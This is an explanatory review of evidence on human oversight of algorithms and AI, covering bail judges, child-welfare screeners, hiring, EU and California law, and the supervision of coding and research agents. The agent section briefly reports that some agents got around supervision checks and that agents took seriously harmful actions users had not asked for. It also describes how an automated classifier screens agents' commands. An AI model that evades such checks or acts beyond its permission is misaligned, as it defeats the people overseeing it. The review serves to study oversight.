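Asking a person for her view before showing her the algorithm's ensures that she has one, but it doesn't teach her to combine the two. Thirty-five radiologists in a study by Agarwal and colleagues read every case alone before seeing the AI's prediction, and the researchers found no sign that the order of reading affected diagnostic quality. The doctors in the seven clinical studies also committed to a judgment first, and they often rejected good advice. Neither source isolates the effect of committing first, so doing so may still protect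 people from automation bias.

Once a person's first view is recorded, software could combine it with the algorithm's. The AUC of 0.88 shows how much there was to gain in radiology. But a doctor who knows that a formula will give her opinion only partial weight has a reason to exaggerate it, and nobody in this experiment had that reason.

Explanations could help prevent double counting, but they may not be enough. If the algorithm in the pneumonia example had listed the shadow and the faint feature separately, the doctor would have known which was new to her. But the older evidence on explanations in general is discouraging. Amin and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that explanations may even increase over-reliance. An explanation that only gives reasons for the answer can make wrong advice more convincing. Telling the radiologists which evidence the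 AI used was not enough either. They knew that it used the same X-ray as they did, but still treated its output as independent.

A forced pause is meant to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that this kind of "cognitive forcing" can reduce over-reliance, and Amin and colleagues mention it as a response to the failure of explanations. But a pause addresses only automation bias, which was rare in the knee study. If it had made those radiologists more attached to their own views, they would have rejected even more good advice. A pause is better suited to work in which people have stopped checking the advice.

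### How much of the algorithm's uncertainty to show

Language models can check claims far faster than people, so several experiments have used them as fact-checking advisers. Early results were poor. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a model correctly identified 90 percent of false political headlines, but its fact checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact checks written by humans did.

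In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied which of an AI model's probabilities people should see. Online participants judged whether factual statements were true, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers first measured *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people judged correctly when the model gave a probability *x* that the statement was true. They used this curve to predict the accuracy of five designs, which they then tested in a second stage. Their plan for that stage, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants, each judging eight statements in each condition.

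| Statements on which the model is confident | Other statements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides | A person decides and sees the probability | Most accurate |
| The model decides | A person decides without advice | No detectable difference from the most accurate |
| A person decides and sees the probability | The same | Best if people must decide everything |
| A person decides and sees one of three levels | The same | No detectable difference from the exact probability |
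| A person decides without advice | The same | Significantly worse than with advice |

All five predictions came within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

Showing people the probability works better than hiding it when the curve *V* bends upward. With invented numbers, suppose people are right 60 percent of the time when they see "50 percent" and 80 percent of the time when they see "90 percent". If both messages are equally common, people are right 70 percent of the time on average. A vaguer message that covers both cases amounts to "70 percent". If people who see that message are right only 66 percent of the time, vagueness lowers accuracy by four percentage points. People did put in less effort when they saw a confident answer, which a vaguer message could have prevented, but the loss was too small to matter.

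Advice from the model helped when people had to decide every case, though they would have been right more often if they had always followed it when the model was confident. Once the model decided those cases itself, its advice on the rest added almost nothing, because its predictions there contained little useful information. People still added value, since the best design was more accurate than letting the model decide everything.

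According to Agarwal and colleagues, the participants gave the model's evidence about the right weight but underused the model because they were overconfident in their own knowledge. The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight. This difference suggests that praising the model's accuracy would not help the participants, who misjudged their own knowledge, but that feedback on their own record might.

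The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends on the probability she sees and not on which other cases the designer shows or automates. Amin and colleagues point out that this assumption typically fails when the person and the AI share evidence. The method's predictions for fact-checking were still accurate, which suggests that the failure did little harm there, but a hospital should not rely on the assumption when a person and an AI read the same X-ray.

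The experiment ran in mid-2024 with GPT-4o, then a leading model. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best design would still pass a substantial though much smaller share of statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. This estimate involved no new participants, so it assumes that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

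### Advising on the cases the person finds hard

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) describes an experiment that changed what an algorithm recommends. In an online game, each of 1,083 players made hiring decisions about 25 fictional applicants. The player knew which job an applicant wanted, and the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All applicants for engineering jobs were good, as were 60 percent of those for sales and 40 percent of those for communications. Someone who made the best use of either the job or the personality type alone would be right 76 percent of the time.

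| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive: the algorithm's most accurate answer for every applicant | 76.2% |
| Triage: predictive, but silent on some types | 78.8% |
| Complementary: the best answer for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% |
| Complementary, but silent on some types | 80.1% |

The predictive algorithm recommended hiring applicants of personality type E because at least half of them, including the engineers, were good. Players didn't need help with engineers, and fewer than half of the other type E applicants were good, so the complementary algorithm recommended rejecting the type. This was wrong for the engineers, but players could see who was an engineer and override the recommendation. With the complementary algorithm, players went against the recommendation in 25.6 percent of decisions, compared with 19.7 percent with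 the predictive one, and they made better decisions.

Withholding advice in some cases is the more familiar form of selective advice. It helped the predictive algorithm by 2.6 points but didn't improve on the complementary one. McLaughlin and Spiess think players found the combined rule too complicated. A perfectly rational player would have done best with it, making one mistake in 25 decisions. They also cite Noti and Chen (2023), who found that people rely more on advice when they don't always get it, and that withholding it in well-chosen cases can make them more accurate.

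Complementary advice is risky if people stop paying attention, because a manager who followed it blindly would reject good engineers. The game was also unusually transparent, since players could look up how job and personality related to quality and knew the algorithm's rule. A hospital rarely knows in such detail what its doctors can see for themselves. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a hospital with records of its doctors' unaided decisions train the algorithm on the mistakes in those records. This assumes that doctors are more willing to take advice on the cases they handle badly.

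The same idea could reduce double counting. Alex Moehring, who worked on both the radiology and the fact-checking experiments, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers might train AI to look at information the person isn't already using. The doctor could then correctly treat the AI's output as independent.

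## Human review of decisions in courts, workplaces and public services

Courts, employers and public agencies often record what an algorithm recommended, what an official decided and what happened afterwards. Researchers can use these records to test whether overriding the algorithm improves decisions in ordinary work, where officials may know far more about a case than laboratory participants do.

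### Bail judges

An American bail judge decides whether someone charged with a crime waits for trial in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant points for facts such as age and prior convictions, and recommended detention for the 16 percent with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges could override the algorithm for any reason. They released 54 percent of the defendants it would have detained and detained 12 percent of those it would have released.

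The law requires these judges to release most defendants while keeping *misconduct* low, which means missed court dates and new arrests. Their overrides are therefore easy to score, except for the selective labels problem: no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got around this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random and some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. They did the same for defendants below various risk scores. This let them estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge.

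On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than if they had picked defendants at random. The 69 percent estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points.

Simpler figures support the same conclusion. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 percent would have done so. These figures imply that only about 9 percent of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, so on average the judges detained people who posed less risk than those they released. The 9 percent is a rough estimate, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7 percent would change it by about six points.

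The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. Luck doesn't seem to explain these differences in skill, since judges' results in earlier cases predicted their results in later ones. The more skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for defendants with similar records, but they apparently made better use of facts outside its formula. Every judge's report also listed the exact charges, the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial officer. In a survey, the more skilled judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the less skilled ones to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and they jailed more low-risk people after another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. Years of experience didn't predict skill,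 but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

Angelova and colleagues checked several goals the judges might have been pursuing other than low misconduct. When they weighted offences by their cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer across racial groups, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

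### Hiring managers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers also had résumés and interviews, and could still hire whomever they preferred.

An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* reports that people hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer, which matters in jobs that half the workers leave within 99 days. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went without a job, such as a yellow applicant over a green one. Across 445 managers and 91,000 hires, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar scores. If managers had made exceptions only when an interview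 revealed something the test had missed, those hires should have stayed longer. In the firms with data on hourly output, the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the judges. The firms recorded hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned down her offers looks as if she overruled the test. The study also compares managers by how often they made exceptions, and doesn't identify a minority whose exceptions turned out well.

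### Child-welfare call screeners

Workers on a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which an algorithm calculated from public records about the family. At the highest levels of risk, a worker needed a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate. The county later discovered that a technical fault had replaced some of the algorithm's inputs with zeros, making some scores wrong.

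De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Their data cover 11,802 referrals from before and after the algorithm's introduction. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 percent of the second.

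Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all families flagged "mandatory" and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. Workers investigated about 45 percent of cases overall, so they were still more likely to investigate a family flagged by mistake than an average family.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers could make these corrections mainly because they had heard the call and could look up the correct values in the original records. They had also learned the job before the algorithm was in use, and people who start with a score on the screen may not learn to read the records as well. The study has no direct measure of harm to children, so it judges the workers by the corrected score and by the agency's own decisions to open cases. It treats them as a group, so it can't identify the best screeners, and it doesn't test whether their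 overrides of *correct* scores were good decisions.

The different measures make it risky to conclude that screeners are better reviewers than judges, but their working conditions were very different. The bail judges usually decided from the written report, before the video hearing. The hearing generally lasted under five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions.

### Field studies from 2025 and 2026

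Newer field experiments are more favourable to people. *Better Together?* (2025), which also concerns child protection, reports that workers supported by an algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The researchers had to estimate the algorithm's performance alone, because no agency could hand such decisions to software for an experiment. The workers' discussion notes suggest that they shifted investigations towards children in greater danger, regardless of the algorithm's score.

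Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised evaluation with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual case records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Their decisions about other children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. This is augmentation because the comparison is with supervisors who had no score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, similarly found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

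In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency a list of cases drawn up either by their manager or entirely by an algorithm. The algorithm's lists lowered the share of cases finished on time by five percentage points. Suggesting a completion date for each case, which is much simpler, raised that share by about four points. Managers may know which analyst can handle which kind of case, and that knowledge is hard to write into an assignment rule.

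### Four purposes of review

Most of these studies test whether human review makes decisions more accurate. An institution may also want a reviewer to notice when the system has broken down, hear the person the decision affects, or take responsibility for the result.

Catching a malfunction is a different job from improving the average decision. A reviewer who watches for malfunctions can leave nearly every decision alone, as long as she reports it when many of them start to look wrong. The Allegheny screeners instead corrected for the fault case by case without discovering it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have discovered it if the screen had shown the inputs behind each score. An agency could improve its chances of catching a malfunction by logging overrides and having someone read the log, because a run of overrides in the same direction is a warning even if no single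 override proves there is a fault.

Human review can be worth having even when it lowers accuracy, because it gives people a hearing and makes an official answer to them. Suppose an agency uses an algorithm to stop the benefits of 1,000 people, of whom 950 are ineligible. A reviewer hears all 1,000 and restores 40 payments, 15 rightly and 25 wrongly. The agency is now right in 940 cases instead of 950. However, 15 eligible people have their payments back, and everyone has had a chance to correct the record and received reasons from a named official, which they can challenge on appeal. Whether these gains justify 25 mistaken payments depends on how bad it is to cut off someone who qualifies, which a count of correct decisions doesn't measure.

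The agency might keep most of these benefits and overturn fewer correct decisions if it let the reviewer restore a payment only when she can record a new fact, such as a hospital stay, and not when she reads the same file differently. This wouldn't prevent every mistake, because the less skilled bail judges went wrong partly by giving too much weight to true facts, such as an out-of-state address.

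A reviewer can hear people and take responsibility only if she has the time to listen and the power to change the outcome. A hearing that takes place after the judge has decided gives the defendant little chance to be heard. It would be unfair to hold a clerk responsible for the decisions she signs if she has 30 seconds for each case.

Making someone answerable for a decision doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, then went back to normal. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges saw recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation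 increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. She attributes this to judges being able to share the blame for a mistake with the recommendation. Both results suggest that judges respond to the risk of blame, which differs from the risk that a defendant will commit a crime.

### Green's critique of human oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules requiring a person in the loop can do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents, which include laws, bills, official guidance and papers on two controversial kinds of American risk score, one of them Allegheny County's. His argument has four steps:

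1. Algorithms that governments use for important decisions are often inaccurate or biased, and they apply fixed rules to people whose circumstances differ.
2. Many policies allow such algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the individual decisions.
3. People can't reliably do the overseeing that these policies expect of them.
4. The condition still makes the algorithm look safe, so it gets less scrutiny. When harm follows, agencies and vendors can shift the blame to the frontline worker who was supposed to prevent it.

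If all four are true, adding a human reviewer removes the objection to a bad system without fixing it. Green wants an agency to justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm until it had won approval. Green doesn't conclude that governments should automate fully or give up algorithms.

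The argument depends mostly on its third step. The bail and hiring studies support that step, while the Allegheny study and the newer child-protection experiments count against it as a general claim. But Green's point is about reliability, and he can answer that the Allegheny screeners succeeded under conditions that many reviewers lack, such as access to the original records. A supporter of oversight rules could accept that and write those conditions into the rules. This would narrow the disagreement considerably, because both sides would then ask for evidence about a particular job instead of trusting human judgment in general.

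Another reply is that the third step treats oversight as a way to correct errors, when some of these policies also aim to protect people's dignity by letting them put their case to a human. That aim can be met even when predictions are poor. But this reply only supports policies that give the reviewer time and authority, and requiring somebody to sign off provides neither.

The fourth step is a claim about politics, and there is less evidence for it. The studies of overrides don't measure whether having a human reviewer makes officials or voters less critical of an algorithm. Albright's findings suggest that blame can also shift the other way, from the judge to the software. Green might reply that this is no better, since the agency can blame the judge while the judge blames the algorithm.

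Under his remedy, officials keep deciding without the algorithm until their agency wins approval, and in Northampton County they did worse that way. Agencies would also struggle to produce evidence about how people use a system before anyone has used it. A limited trial that compares cases with and without the algorithm, as in Northampton, seems the best solution, provided that the public can see the results before the agency extends it.

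### What the law requires of a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

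These safeguards are mostly meant to give people a hearing and make someone responsible for the decision, so an organisation may still be able to provide them even though reviewers often make worse predictions. It needs reviewers who read what the person has written and can reverse the decision. The likely obstacle is time. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green observes that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review.

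Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can try to escape it by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. European data protection authorities have said that such token involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. To tell a real review from a token one, a regulator still has to look at how the reviewer works. The override rate isn't enough, because the better and worse bail judges overrode the algorithm equally often.

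Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used for hiring, credit, public benefits and law enforcement, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, whoever uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

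An organisation can easily give people the power to override an algorithm. The bail judges had that power, were trained on the scoring system and could see a list of the factors behind every score, so their court would probably have met much of Article 14. Their overrides still made decisions worse. The article specifies what an overseer must be able to do, and an organisation could comply without ever checking whether its overseers improve decisions.

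Awareness of automation bias is another modest safeguard. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts pieces of student work with deliberately wrong scores. When a score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22 percent further from the right one if the score was labelled as coming from AI rather than a person. People whom the software has judged too harshly most need a reviewer's help, but the experts were more reluctant to correct harsh scores when they were attributed to AI. As for anomalies, the Allegheny screeners coped with a fault nobody had prepared them for, but they had the original records. An overseer who sees only the output would have nothing to check it against.

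California's law is the most specific about what the reviewer must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). Employers may not discipline or dismiss a worker based on an automated system alone. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision using the information behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The employer may not use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also give the worker a written notice naming someone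 to contact, and the worker may ask for a description of the data the system used. The state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors can all enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

*California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, in National Law Review, gives an example of how human review could work. Software checks employees' timecards and flags one employee as chronically absent. The reviewer opens his file and finds that he was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the output to dismiss him. Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, the leave is a fact the software missed. The Allegheny study suggests that people can find such facts when they have access to the records.

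But the law may not require the reviewer to open the file. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes a duty to conduct "an independent investigation", which summaries of the final law don't mention. CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that the reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the output. A reviewer who goes back to the timecards will find the same absences and may take them for confirmation. The law also requires the notice only when the employer announces its decision, so the employee may not get a chance to mention the leave until he has lost his job. An employer who wants the review to catch such errors should ask him about the absences before deciding.

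## Supervising AI agents and checking their work

An AI *agent* carries out a task through a long series of actions. It may take hundreds before it has a result, while a manager who reviews a dismissal has only one decision to check. A coding agent, for example, reads files, changes them, runs commands and tests the program. A person can approve each action in advance, interrupt the task, or review the finished work.

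| Supervision | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A dangerous command, before it does harm | A series of harmless steps towards the wrong goal | A decision every few steps, often in the middle of other work |
| Interruption during the task | A wrong turn, while there is still time to change course | Damage done before anyone notices | Watching the agent, or answering its alerts |
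| Review of the finished work | Faults in the result as a whole | Harm done along the way | Reading and testing work that the reviewer didn't do |

A developer may know that a database holds the only copy of customers' orders, which the agent can't tell from the code. Her knowledge protects the orders only if she is paying attention when the agent proposes to delete them. All three kinds of supervision also depend on the agent being unable to get around the checks, but some agents got around them in 2026.

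### Approving each action

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally needed users' approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed, as people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. In August 2026, the company made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, software checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

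Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the new default largely with the company's own figures. Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one of each tester's prompts was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

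Auto mode alone would have stopped 937 dangerous commands. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have stopped only six more, and 110 would still have got past both. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

The experiment gave people little chance to use knowledge of their own. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no customers' orders to protect. Software can learn to recognise commands that would look dangerous to anyone. Developers might do better at spotting a command that looks routine but that they know would be dangerous on their own systems. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the software would block safe ones.

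Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

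### What a 97 percent approval rate can mean

Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and 30 of the actions would do harm. A careful user who rejects those 30 and a careless user who rejects 30 at random both approve 97 percent of the requests, but the careless user lets about 29 of the harmful actions through. A high approval rate can therefore mean that the agent rarely proposes anything harmful, that the user isn't checking, or both. Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

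To tell whether the agent is working well or the user is checking carelessly, a company needs to know which actions the user should have rejected. It can plant commands it knows are bad, without running them, as in the experiment. It can also ask an expert with plenty of time to judge a random sample of real actions without seeing what the user decided. Response times also help, since nobody can read a long command in half a second. If rejections fall during a session while the actions stay equally risky, the user is probably tiring.

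The testers rejected 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while Claude Code's users reject 3 percent of all prompts. By this comparison, the testers were inattentive but not clicking at random, though the comparison is rough because the two groups are different people.

Users are much more critical when Claude Code presents a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39 percent of plans. Some of those plans may have been good, since a user can reject one just because she has thought of something she would like better. But the agent can't look up what she would like, so one question about the goal may make better use of her attention than 50 about individual commands.

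### Interrupting a running task

People who have used Claude Code for longer approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users who had completed roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5 to 9 percent of the agent's steps over the same range.

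Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It adds that some of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings. The most experienced users are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start. These figures don't show whether the interruptions improved the work.

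OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the six months before September 2026, the company's own researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

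When the researcher intervened, she may have corrected a mistake, supplied a missing fact or changed her mind about what she wanted, and the agent might sometimes have succeeded without her. To measure how much the interventions helped, OpenAI would have to let some tasks run without them and compare the results. It could choose these tasks at random from those where a failure would do little harm.

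Interrupting agents also becomes harder as people run more of them at once. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Nobody can watch three agents closely while doing their own job, so a supervisor depends on the agents, or on monitoring software, to alert her when she needs to look.

### Reviewing more code than people can read

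Developers usually submit a change to a program as a *pull request*, which colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The company supplied its records but took no part in the analysis, which covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

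Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The researchers' cautious estimate is that AI use accounted for an increase of about 46 percent, though developers chose when and how much to use it.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

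These percentages imply that people commented on more pull requests than before, but that the total number of pull requests grew much faster. For every 1,000 pull requests at the start, about 390 had a human comment and 110 had no human review. By the end, there were 3,100 for every original 1,000, of which about 650 had a human comment and 990 had no human review. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment, which raise the same doubt as the 97 percent approval rate.

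He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the missing human reviews would have caught little, or the automated reviews caught most of the same faults. But these measures don't cover service failures or code that is hard to maintain, which may take longer to appear. Developers also learn how a program works by reviewing each other's changes, and bug counts don't measure how much of that learning is lost when they review less.

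Public projects show a less dramatic pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted. For people who ran whole fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 percent. Their work had received less review even in early 2024, when their review rate was about 50 percent and the researchers could detect no AI use.

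Having AI review code first may not relieve human reviewers either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found in a survey that developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, though overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt it. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review and track which code people no longer read. That way, a company chooses where to use its reviewers, as in deferral, instead of leaving the choice to whoever runs out of time.

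### Research that its reviewers rejected

Research is harder to check than code. Code can be tested by running it, but an experiment can run perfectly and still fail to answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

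The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Yet the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned to spend at least 36 hours exploring three methods but settled on the first after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

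The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the authors. But the reviewers listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The authors could tell which faults were fatal. Someone with that knowledge might have saved most of the six days by interrupting after five hours, though the study didn't test this.

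The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision, but this doesn't prove it was a good judge. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Kirgis and colleagues would need to test it on good papers too.

Two papers are a small sample. The authors knew they were grading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on the same questions. Most reviewers know a subject less well and might have missed some of the problems the authors caught. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways, and the team plans to test newer models.

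### Helping people rate what an AI produces

AI companies also pay people to rate their models' answers, and use the ratings to train and test the models. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested ways of combining human and AI ratings of whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable judgments that matched the most common one.

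People rated the 280 sentences on which this confidence was 62 percent or lower, and the AI's rating was used for the rest. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3 percent of the time. The combination was right on 89.3 percent of all the sentences, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone and 80.6 percent for people alone. The gain is small because people rated only 15 percent of the sentences, so their 10.8-point advantage on those sentences raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points (0.15 × 10.8).

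The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 difficult sentences, depending on whether the AI was right.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |

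Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning helped raters most when the AI was right, but made them rely on it too much when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence didn't solve the problem. Seeing only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because raters still had to reach their own conclusion. Only this form of assistance significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 percent.

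When raters saw evidence and decided by majority vote, they were right about 84.5 percent of the difficult sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3 percent. Practice may explain part of this gain, because some of the raters had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, with more practised raters, the system reached 90.3 percent when the raters had no assistance. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no assistance.

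The study of AI safety judgments by Shi and colleagues, which shares an author with the DeepMind work, found a similar problem on a wider range of tasks. One form of assistance split a question into parts and filled in the answers the model was confident about. With this help, raters' majority votes were right on 64.5 percent of the items, up from 62.5 percent without it. But on the items the model got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent, so they corrected far fewer of the mistakes that a supervisor is there to correct.

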